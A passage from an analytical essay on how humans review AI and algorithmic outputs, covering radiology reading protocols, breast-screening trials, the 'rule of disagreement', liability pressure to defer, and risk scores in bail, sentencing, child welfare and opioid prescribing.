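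As the odds calculation showed, a program's agreement should make a doctor more confident only if she judged the scan independently. The same rule applies to agreement between colleagues, so it depends less on the distinction between trust and reliance. But colleagues who agree can compare reasons, and may discover that one was following the other. A doctor usually can't compare reasons with a program, so the hospital has to protect her independence by controlling when she sees the program's output.

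### Reading before or after the output

In an *independent first reading*, the doctor records a judgement before seeing the system's output. A hospital could set it up like this:

1. The doctor reads the scan and enters her finding.
2. The software locks the entry and then shows the program's output.
3. If the two differ, she looks at the scan again and keeps or changes her finding.
4. The hospital stores her first finding, the output and her final finding.

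Alternatively, the doctor can read the scan with the program's marks already on it and enter a single finding. This is quicker and can work well. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw AI suggestions during the consultation included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for physicians without AI. But that comparison doesn't show whether they would have done even better by recording their own diagnosis before seeing the suggestions. Most of the evidence has this limitation. Of the 88 studies of diagnosis that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, which shows whether a program helps but not when to show its output.

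*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compares having the clinician give the first opinion with having a customised ChatGPT give it. In the published version, total scores were three percentage points higher when the program went first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, however, clinicians who saw the program's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

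This result counts against independent first readings, at least with a program this good. The program alone had a median score of 89.5%, while clinicians without it averaged 75%. When an adviser is that much better than the reviewer, following it more closely will tend to raise the reviewer's score. The researchers didn't plant errors in the program's answers, so the trial couldn't show how well either order protects against wrong ones. Still, scores fell in 12 cases and rose in 52 after clinicians who had gone first saw the program's opinion.

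In the trial, clinicians who went first gave their answers to the program along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the program's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, but only 3% when the program had. The clinician's answers seem to have influenced the program, so its agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. For the first readings to be independent, neither the doctor nor the program can be given the other's answer beforehand. This is easy to ensure with software that takes only an image, but harder with a chatbot, because the doctor can type anything into it.

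Reading first also takes longer. Clinicians who followed the instructions averaged 723 seconds per case when they went first and 631 seconds when the program went first. An extra minute and a half would matter little in a difficult diagnosis, but it would add about an hour to the work of a radiologist with 40 scans to read.

### Forcing the reviewer to think

A doctor can technically complete an independent first reading by typing "normal" and waiting for the program's answer. *Forced reflection* is meant to prevent this by making her reason before she sees the output, for example by writing down the evidence for her diagnosis and rating her confidence. Pozzi and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos call such devices "cognitive forcing functions" and report in the title that they can reduce overreliance on AI.

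Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested something similar with 96 physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases and rated their confidence before seeing ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician moved on to the next case. If not, the physician could revise the diagnosis. The four groups differed only in what they read about responsibility:

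| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminders of responsibility when the diagnoses differed | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Only the reminders at the moment of disagreement helped. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference, and telling them that responsibility was shared equally made their confidence a much worse guide to their accuracy and may also have made them less accurate.

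Physicians who saw the reminders changed their diagnoses more often than the group without a statement, so the reminders didn't work by making physicians resist advice. The group with shared responsibility also changed its diagnoses more often but got fewer right, so the reminders seem to have helped physicians choose which advice to accept.

Every group in this trial recorded a diagnosis first, so the trial can't show how much that step contributed. The reminders also appeared after the output, while forced reflection, strictly defined, comes before it. Each group had only 24 physicians. Liu and Wu also warn that doctors might start to ignore the reminders over time. Still, the result refines the rule about naming a responsible person. Stating responsibility in a contract or on an opening screen may do little for accuracy, even if it settles who must answer for an error. A reminder seems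 to work better when the doctor has a particular conflict to resolve.

### Sorting cases by score

A program can also control how much review each case gets. In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a program could reduce their workload. According to Lund University, the program gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

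The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. Earlier results, summarised in Nordic Life Science's *AI*, showed that the procedure detected 29% more cancers and reduced reading by 44%, with no increase in false positives. Double reading 100 mammograms takes 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112, enough for one reader on 88 mammograms and two on the other 12.

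Finding more cancers at screening isn't enough to show that the procedure is safe, because some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm, and the single readings may have missed dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that didn't detect them and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published these results in January 2026:

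| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the analysis, the researchers had decided to count the procedure as no worse if the upper end of the confidence interval was below 1.20, so it passed narrowly. The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as acknowledging that the trial wasn't large enough to show superiority. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

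The MASAI trial provides much stronger evidence than the experiments with written cases, because researchers followed real patients until any missed cancers had time to appear. But the trial tested sorting and marking together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The radiologists also didn't read independently of the program. MASAI shows that a protocol without independent readings can work well if the whole arrangement, including the people, has been tested on patients like those it will serve.

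Sorting creates its own risk of automation bias. A radiologist who knows that a mammogram is in the low-risk pile may look less carefully, and no second radiologist will read it. A hospital could mix the piles so that she can't tell which is which, or secretly send a sample of low-risk cases for double reading. In an interview with AJMC (2026), the radiology researcher Michael Bernstein said that hospitals should pay close attention to the threshold a program uses to sort scans for a rare abnormality.

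### The program as second reader

According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, ordinary double reading in breast screening typically has two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and the case goes to arbitration if they disagree. Screening programmes differ in details such as how much the readers learn about each other's findings. A hospital can replace one radiologist with a computer program and keep the rest of the procedure.

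*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested replacing one of two human readers of photographs of the back of the eye with a program, and sending disagreements to arbitration. This substantially reduced the reading work while keeping accuracy comparable in some settings. The study recommends the arrangement mainly for research centres, which already need several independent readings of every image.

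The time saved depends on how often the readers disagree. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites studies in which radiologists disagreed on 1% to 3% of chest X-rays in a mix of cases like that in daily practice. If a program disagrees with radiologists about as rarely, the arbitrator will have little to do. If it raises many false alarms, arbitration may take more time than the second radiologist's reading did.

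### Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) argue on philosophical grounds for a similar protocol. Under their *rule of disagreement*, a doctor may go ahead if an autonomous diagnostic system confirms her initial diagnosis. If the system contradicts it, the conflict counts as a "disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician".

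The argument starts from how doctors handle disagreement. Two qualified doctors who have seen the same evidence are roughly equals, so neither can simply dismiss the other's opinion. They settle the matter by exchanging reasons, or they find that they need more tests. The doctor in charge then makes the decision and can explain it.

A doctor can't settle a disagreement with a diagnostic program through discussion, because the program can't change its diagnosis in response to her reasons or give reasons of its own. Kempt and Nagel accept that some methods show which features of an image influenced an output. But they think the doctor has to interpret those features using her own assumptions, so she gets more evidence rather than another person's reasoning. Changing the program's settings until it produces a sensible answer would be no better, since the program was meant to check her diagnosis.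 She is left with an objection that she can neither answer nor responsibly ignore. A second doctor can discuss the case with her and share responsibility for the result. Kempt and Nagel conclude that, with a second doctor involved, doctors and patients don't have to trust the machine and can expect it to be reliable, as they would any other tool.

Kempt and Nagel support this with an analogy. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees with her but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think we wouldn't allow the doctor to adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it.

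This seems wrong. The colleague's death makes it impossible to ask questions, but it doesn't make the diagnosis less likely to be correct. If the colleague was right far more often than she was, the doctor could reasonably change her mind and take responsibility for the new diagnosis herself. She would still be wise to ask somebody else if there was time, because the disagreement shows that one of the diagnoses is wrong. That is also a better argument for the rule, because the rule sends the second doctor to the cases where somebody has certainly made a mistake.

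In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel worry that a doctor could evade the rule by looking at the program's diagnosis first and working backwards to a matching one of her own. They propose software that only reacts to a doctor's diagnosis, and an appeal to professional ethics. The calculation below suggests that a hospital shouldn't depend on the appeal alone.

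### The rule with 1,000 patients

Of the 1,000 patients in the odds calculation, 100 have a bleed. The program has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the doctor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the program and the doctor read independently, they disagree about 188 patients, who go to a second doctor. They make the same error on 11 others (2 missed bleeds and 9 false alarms), and those errors go unnoticed.

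If the doctor copies the program, they never disagree. Nobody goes to a second doctor, and all 100 of the program's errors pass, including 10 missed bleeds and 90 false alarms. A doctor who copies half of the outputs at random and reads the other scans independently falls halfway between:

| How the doctor reads | Cases sent to a second doctor | Shared errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 188 | 11 |
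| Copies half of the outputs | 94 | About 56 |
| Copies every output | 0 | 100 |

Suppose the second doctor is as accurate as the first and also reads independently. The 188 disputed patients include 26 with a bleed. She finds about 21 of them and raises about 16 false alarms among the other 162. Altogether, the hospital misses about 7 bleeds and raises about 25 false alarms, for a total of about 32 errors. The first doctor alone would make 110 errors, and the program alone would make 100.

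The doctor who copies every answer repeats the program's 100 errors, but the hospital's records show perfect agreement, which a manager could easily mistake for a sign of quality. The hospital should question very low rates of disagreement. With these figures, a doctor who reads independently should disagree with the program about 19% of the time. If she disagrees 3% of the time, she is probably copying, unless she and the program are both much more accurate than the hospital thought.

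In Stockholm they were much more accurate, and the radiologists certainly read independently, because the researchers ran the programs only afterwards. The on-call radiologists and the best program disagreed on 45 to 87 of the 3,902 scans, depending on how many false alarms they shared. Under the rule, a second radiologist would have read only those scans. If she had settled every disagreement correctly, the hospital would have missed 7 bleeds, compared with 8 when a senior colleague reread every scan. No real arbitrator would be perfect, but the rule could save a lot of work here if the on-call radiologists kept reading as carefully as they did without a program.

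### Does agreement need a second doctor too?

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that Kempt and Nagel require too little of doctors when the program agrees with them. Two doctors may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. They discover this by comparing reasons, which they should do whether or not they agree. A doctor can't compare reasons with an opaque program, so she needs a justification for treating its output as confirmation.

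Jongsma and Sand conclude that if a second doctor is required when a doctor and a program disagree, one is also required when they agree. Every patient would then need two doctors and a program, which would take longer than using no program. They consider this a considerable reason to reject the rule. They would rather make programs easier to interpret and train doctors for new duties, such as watching for a fall in a program's accuracy and checking the quality of the data it receives.

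Agreement between a doctor and the program needs a justification, but that doesn't mean each agreement needs another doctor. In the example, the first doctor and the program agreed on 812 scans and were both wrong about 11 of them. Pozzi and colleagues note that such "false confirmation" can make a doctor surer of a wrong diagnosis. But if the second doctor also read those 812 scans, she would object to about 97 of the findings and be right in only 10 of those cases. The hospital would then have 97 new disputes to settle, nearly all of them about patients it had already diagnosed correctly.

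A hospital can instead use its own record to justify relying on agreement between the doctor and the program. If it rereads a random 5% of agreed cases, about 41 of the 812, it can estimate over time how often such agreements are wrong. It should make separate estimates for agreed bleeds and agreed normal scans. In the example, the doctor and the program are wrong about 9 of the 81 patients they both think have a bleed, but only 2 of the 731 they both think are healthy. A hospital with a little spare time should therefore recheck the agreed bleeds first, unless a missed bleed would be so harmful that even 2 in 731 is too many.

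These protocols work only if the doctor makes her own reading before she sees the program's output. Otherwise, Jongsma and Sand's objection succeeds, because her agreement with the program no longer justifies much confidence.

### When the two disagree about treatment

Pozzi and colleagues, who include Jongsma and Sand, have since criticised every standard way of settling these conflicts. They use the case of a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung. An imaginary program, PE-TER, recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker would only monitor the patient. They assume that PE-TER performs about as well as clinicians and that the hospital has used it for more than five years.

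*Deferring* to PE-TER would ignore evidence that only Dr Parker has. She can see that the patient is stable, and she has heard about the patient's bad experience with blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues also think that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. Their main point doesn't depend on this criticism, which has become harder to defend for diagnosis from written cases, where the customised ChatGPT did much better than clinicians working without it.

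Overruling PE-TER would waste whatever it could contribute. Many guidelines require that a person be able to overrule an AI system, but Pozzi and colleagues complain that these guidelines don't specify when a person should do so. They mention the 2015 crash on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, in which five people were seriously injured after staff overruled a computerised safety system. In the hospital, PE-TER's recommendation might lead Dr Parker to reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, which would neither defer to the system nor overrule it.

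A second opinion takes time, and a clot in the lung may need prompt treatment. The second doctor might also recommend something else, such as a drug that dissolves clots, and leave Dr Parker with three options instead of two.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that the right response depends on what the disagreement is about. Dr Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or be trying to avoid different harms. A full dose guards against another clot and monitoring guards against a bleed, so both recommendations are cautious. Dr Parker could wait and reconsider, repeat a test, adjust the dose or refer the patient to a specialist. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should cover every disagreement between clinicians and AI.

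This is convincing for treatment, where the right choice depends partly on the patient's attitude to risk. It is less convincing for the scan case, where either there is a bleed or there isn't, and another radiologist can look at the same image within minutes. Kempt and Nagel proposed their rule for diagnosis, and it seems best to apply it only there.

Even for treatment, a hospital without a protocol leaves each doctor to handle disagreements with the program by habit. It could at least ask the doctor to record why she disagrees. If she has information that the program lacks, she can act on it and note what it was. If the disagreement is over how to weigh the same findings, she can ask a colleague when there is time. If it is over which risk to accept, she can ask the patient. In an emergency, she should be able to decide alone and have somebody review the decision afterwards.

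### How liability pushes doctors to defer

A good protocol can still fail if doctors are afraid to disagree with the program. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, and it adds that some hospitals keep a permanent record of AI findings on the images. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and is wrong, the patient's lawyer can show the flag to the jury.

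Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might judge radiologists who miss a diagnosis. Their experiment, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two imaginary lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72.9% did when the AI had found it. In the chest case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer that the radiologist missed.

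Jurors were more favorable to the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. Some participants were told the AI's *false omission rate*, the share of its negative results that are wrong. When the AI had missed the bleed, a third of them sided with the patient, compared with half of those who weren't told the rate. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were also less likely to blame a radiologist who had disagreed with it. A hospital that has tested its program locally can supply these figures, so local testing, which protects patients, may also protect doctors from blame.

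The reading procedure also made a large difference to how people judged a radiologist's mistake. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI flag for a brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again with the flag. The mistake and the patient's outcome were the same in both, but 74.7% of people sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist read it twice. Because the second version added a reading and placed it before the flag, the experiment can't separate the effects of those two changes.

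People who read a short description of a case may not decide as a real jury would after days of evidence. These participants also saw only cases in which the radiologist was wrong and the patient came to harm. Such cases are the ones that realistically lead to lawsuits, which helps explain why the incentive is lopsided. In the 1,000-patient example, the program flags 99 scans that the doctor reads as normal, and she is right about 81 of them. She is unlikely to be sued over those 81, but she might be sued over any of the other 18, and the flag would count against her. Her safest policy is to accept every flag, even though most of the flags she disagrees with are false alarms.

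Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, describes the incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." When doctors defer to AI for this reason, patients face anxiety and unnecessary tests, and healthcare costs rise for everyone. Such deference would also undermine the rule of disagreement. If the doctor changes her finding to match every flag before she enters it, none of those 99 scans reaches a second doctor.

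Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. A shield that covered only doctors who followed a program's advice would make the problem worse, because it would make following the advice even safer for them. A hospital can do more by locking the doctor's first reading into the record, to show that she examined the scan herself, and by sending cases where she disagrees with the program to a colleague. A doctor who rejects a flag then doesn't have to decide alone. Jurors may well be more lenient towards two doctors who agreed than towards one who dismissed the program's warning, though these experiments didn't test that.

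## Review of risk scores

The review protocols for diagnosis depend on someone being able to settle a disagreement by examining the case more closely. They are hard to apply to predictions, because a judge who doubts a risk score can't see in advance what will happen at next month's hearing.

### Why a prediction is harder to check than a scan

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes diagnostic tasks from prognostic ones. People can in principle know the right diagnosis now, but a prognosis is about something that hasn't happened yet, so every person and every model will make some mistakes. A second judge who reads the same file can offer another prediction but can't find out whose is right.

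Even knowing the outcome does little to show whether a single score was right. If 30% of the people with a certain score miss court, the other 70% will turn up, and that doesn't show the score was wrong. Testing a score requires data on many people. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six American pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. They add that very few studies check the accuracy of the percentages a tool gives. So a judge may have decent evidence that a tool ranks defendants better than chance, but almost none that its percentages are right.

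A decision based on a risk score can also change the outcome the score predicts. If a hospital gives antibiotics to a patient with a high sepsis score and the patient never develops sepsis, the score may have been a false alarm or the drugs may have worked.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Courts see how defendants behave on release only if a judge releases them, and a bank sees whether an applicant repays a loan only if it approves the loan. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which the decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone can record.

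Suppose 200 defendants have the same score, which is supposed to mean a 30% risk of missing court. A judge releases 120 of them, and 24 of those (20%) miss court. The score looks too high, but two very different stories fit this record:

| | The judge detains the riskier people | The judge detains people at random |
|---|---|---|
| Released people who miss court | 24 of 120 | 24 of 120 |
| Detained people who would have missed court | 36 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
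| True risk for all 200 | 30% | 20% |

If the judge picked out the riskier people, the score was exactly right and her judgement added something to it, but if she detained people at random, the score was too high and her judgement added nothing. The court's records contain only the top row, which is the same in both cases. They are consistent with a true risk anywhere from 12%, if every detained person would have come to court, to 52%, if none would have. A developer who built a new tool from these records would put the risk at 20%, even if the true figure was 30%.

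This uncertainty can be very large in practice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared bail judges with an algorithm in a city where 83% of defendants were released before trial. Without assumptions about how the other 17% would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

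Randomly assigning cases to judges can supply some of the missing information. Suppose a more lenient judge in such a court releases 190 of another 200 people with the same score. If 57 of them miss court, the risk is about 30%, and if 38 do, it is about 20%. The ten people she detains can't change either figure much. Angelova and colleagues used this idea, extending the trend from lenient judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

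### What the reviewer can still judge

A judge can check whether the inputs to a risk score are right, even though she can't check the prediction itself. The PSA printout lists the events behind each score, so a defendant can point out that a listed conviction belongs to someone else with the same name.

She can also ask whether the score leaves out something relevant. This is harder because she has to know how strongly the missing fact is connected with the outcome. Suppose an out-of-state address were twice as common among people who miss court as among people who attend. Such an address would raise a 30% risk to about 46%, so the defendant would still be more likely to attend than not. Judges may overrate such facts, as the less accurate judges in Angelova's study did with out-of-state addresses in particular. A judge also has to avoid counting a fact twice, as she would if she detained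 someone for missed court dates that had already raised the score.

Finally, the judge can ask whether the risk justifies the action. If she jails ten people who each have a 30% risk of missing court, she prevents about three missed dates and jails about seven people who would have come. No tool can determine whether that is acceptable. She should also ask whether the action would help, because the court can't always reduce a high risk. For instance, cash bail may not help a defendant who forgets court dates, but a text message reminder might.

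These questions are easier to separate if the judge sees a score without a recommendation. A recommendation already contains somebody else's answer to the question of what risk is acceptable. In Albright's bail study, adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same, as McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?*

### A score and an officer's report

A probation officer who writes a report on a defendant may predict his behaviour less accurately than the tool does, but a judge or defence lawyer can question her about how she reached her prediction. If she writes that he has no stable job, they can ask whether she phoned the employer. If she calls him unreliable, they can ask what she means and whether she would still say so if she knew he missed his last court date because he was in hospital. She has vouched for her claims about this defendant and may have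 to withdraw them under questioning.

A judge who has only the score cannot get answers to these questions, so she must decide for herself how to interpret the hospital stay.

The officer's advantage over the score helps only if somebody uses it. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the judge usually decides from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasts less than five minutes, the defendant appears by video and the prosecutor almost never attends. The report includes the algorithm's recommendation and, in about 8% of cases, an officer's advice to depart from it, nearly always in favour of detention. In a hearing like that, the officer's opinion is about as hard to challenge as the score, and its inputs are less clear.

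### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether officials notice wrong scores in real cases. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20, based on hundreds of items in public records, showing the risk that the child would later be removed from home or reported again. The highest-risk cases were labeled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

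The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some inputs, often by recording a zero where the family had a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 reports in which workers could choose whether to investigate. Workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake.

Workers did better when the fault made a score too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices, as the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

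The workers could look at the original records as well as the score, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts helped, and wonder whether workers who start after a tool is in place will do as well. Because the study compares the workers with the score the tool *should* have shown, it is evidence that people can catch faulty inputs, but not that they predict better than a working tool. The workers still investigated more than half of the families with a mistaken mandatory label, though some of the calls may have justified an investigation.

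### Bail judges who override

Angelova and colleagues studied a harder task, overriding a tool that was working normally. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

A judge may override a tool because she disagrees about who is risky or because she wants to release more people in general. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better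 by choosing their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split in the journal version.

The successful judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and for defendants with similar records. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the tool didn't have. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

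The court cannot reliably limit overrides to its best judges. Some judges are worth listening to, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify which ones. The comparison also assumes that judges should care only about missed court dates and new arrests. The law in this city requires them to do so, and the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants.

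Making judges more accountable may not help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct barely changed, so the judges had apparently made decisions that were safer for themselves but no better.

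### Sentencing and the aims a score leaves out

Judges who override a risk score at sentencing may have reasons other than a different prediction of risk. Virginia introduced a risk score for nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s to keep low-risk people out of prison. The 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* compares offenders just on either side of the cutoff for recommending diversion. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

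Judges departed from the tool most consistently for young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The tool raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment relative to older defendants by 4 percentage points. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had fully complied with the tool.

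The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), finds no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In its simulations, strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people. If we think a 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence than a 40-year-old for the same crime, many of the judges' departures from the score were correct, even when the score predicted the risk accurately. Counting every departure as a mistake would make these judges look incompetent.

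### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Randomisation allows a cleaner test of whether a score improves decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers assigned cases at random so that the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about half of them. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

The design partly avoids the selective labels problem. Two large random groups should contain about the same proportion of people who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. If the judge releases more of these people without bail when she sees the score, she must be imposing unnecessary bail on fewer of them. Researchers can therefore estimate how much the score changes her error rate without knowing the error rate.

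The counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint show how often she departed from the recommendation:

| Recommendation | Judge hadn't seen it and decided otherwise | Judge had seen it and decided otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge somewhat more likely to agree with it but had no significant effect on her accuracy. Following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. The researchers also tested Llama 3, an older open language model, and it too was harsher than the judge. That result is weak evidence about current models.

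*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) is the final report and covers the whole trial. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% were released without cash bail when officials saw the PSA, compared with 58% when they didn't. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group were accused of a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't differ significantly either.

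Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates, so the PSA may not have predicted well who would do so. Second, bail itself may have little effect. They estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, in which case even perfect predictions would have given officials little to act on.

The algorithm did better than most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, while the PSA's recommendations did worse than the judge in Wisconsin. The studies examined different tools in different places, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues kept the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. The Wisconsin researchers tested the tool's actual recommendations, including the county's choice of when to recommend bail. A tool can rank people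 well and still recommend bail far too often, which is a good reason for a court to review the thresholds for recommending bail as a matter of policy rather than leave each judge to correct them case by case.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their 2026 review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is partly because judges often override the tools, and there is little evidence on when those overrides improve decisions.

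### When a score displaces a patient's own word

A reviewer often needs the person concerned to tell her that an input is wrong or that something is missing, but a score can make her less willing to listen. Pozzi, who has written with Durán about the NarxCare score for opioid misuse, focuses on this problem in *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023). She argues that such systems can cause *epistemic injustice*, a wrong done to someone as a person who knows things. One form is testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for giving speakers less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice.

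The journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in *Wired* in 2021 that a hospital had refused further opioids to a woman with severe pain from endometriosis, and that her gynaecologist had then stopped treating her, citing NarxCare. Her score was probably high because the database listed medicine that vets had prescribed for her dogs under her name. She could easily have explained this, but a doctor who already suspects a patient of misusing drugs may take the explanation for an excuse.

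BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* (2023) gives Pozzi's reasons for thinking doctors shouldn't judge patients' credibility by these scores. Automation bias may lead doctors to believe the score over the patient without good grounds. Accidental correlations may produce wrong scores, especially for patients from disadvantaged groups. One system can also repeat the same injustice in many consultations, whereas a prejudiced doctor affects only their own patients. *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Tech* (2022) argues that such harms matter morally even when the person suffers no other harm. On that view, doctors would have wronged the woman with the dogs even if another hospital had treated her pain the same day.

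A defender of the scores can reply that doctors disbelieved patients in pain long before they had software. Some patients do hide other prescriptions, and a doctor who ignores the record may contribute to an overdose. If a score is more accurate than a doctor's impression, it could protect an honest patient from a prejudiced doctor. So we should compare care that uses the score with the care patients would get without it, not with care from an ideally fair doctor.

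This reply is right that a doctor doesn't wrong a patient just by giving weight to evidence against what the patient says. But its argument depends on the scores being accurate, and Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports discouraging results from the first external evaluation of a similar score developed by the health software company Epic. The reply also leaves out the simpler problem that an opioid score estimates the risk of addiction or overdose, not whether the patient is telling the truth about her pain. Someone at high risk of addiction can also have a broken leg. The score may be a reason to choose a different drug or watch her more closely, but it is a poor reason to disbelieve her. A doctor can avoid much of the harm by going through the prescriptions behind the score with the patient before drawing any conclusion from it.

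### Loomis and the duty to have other reasons

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how a judge may use a risk score in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge them because the company kept its method secret.

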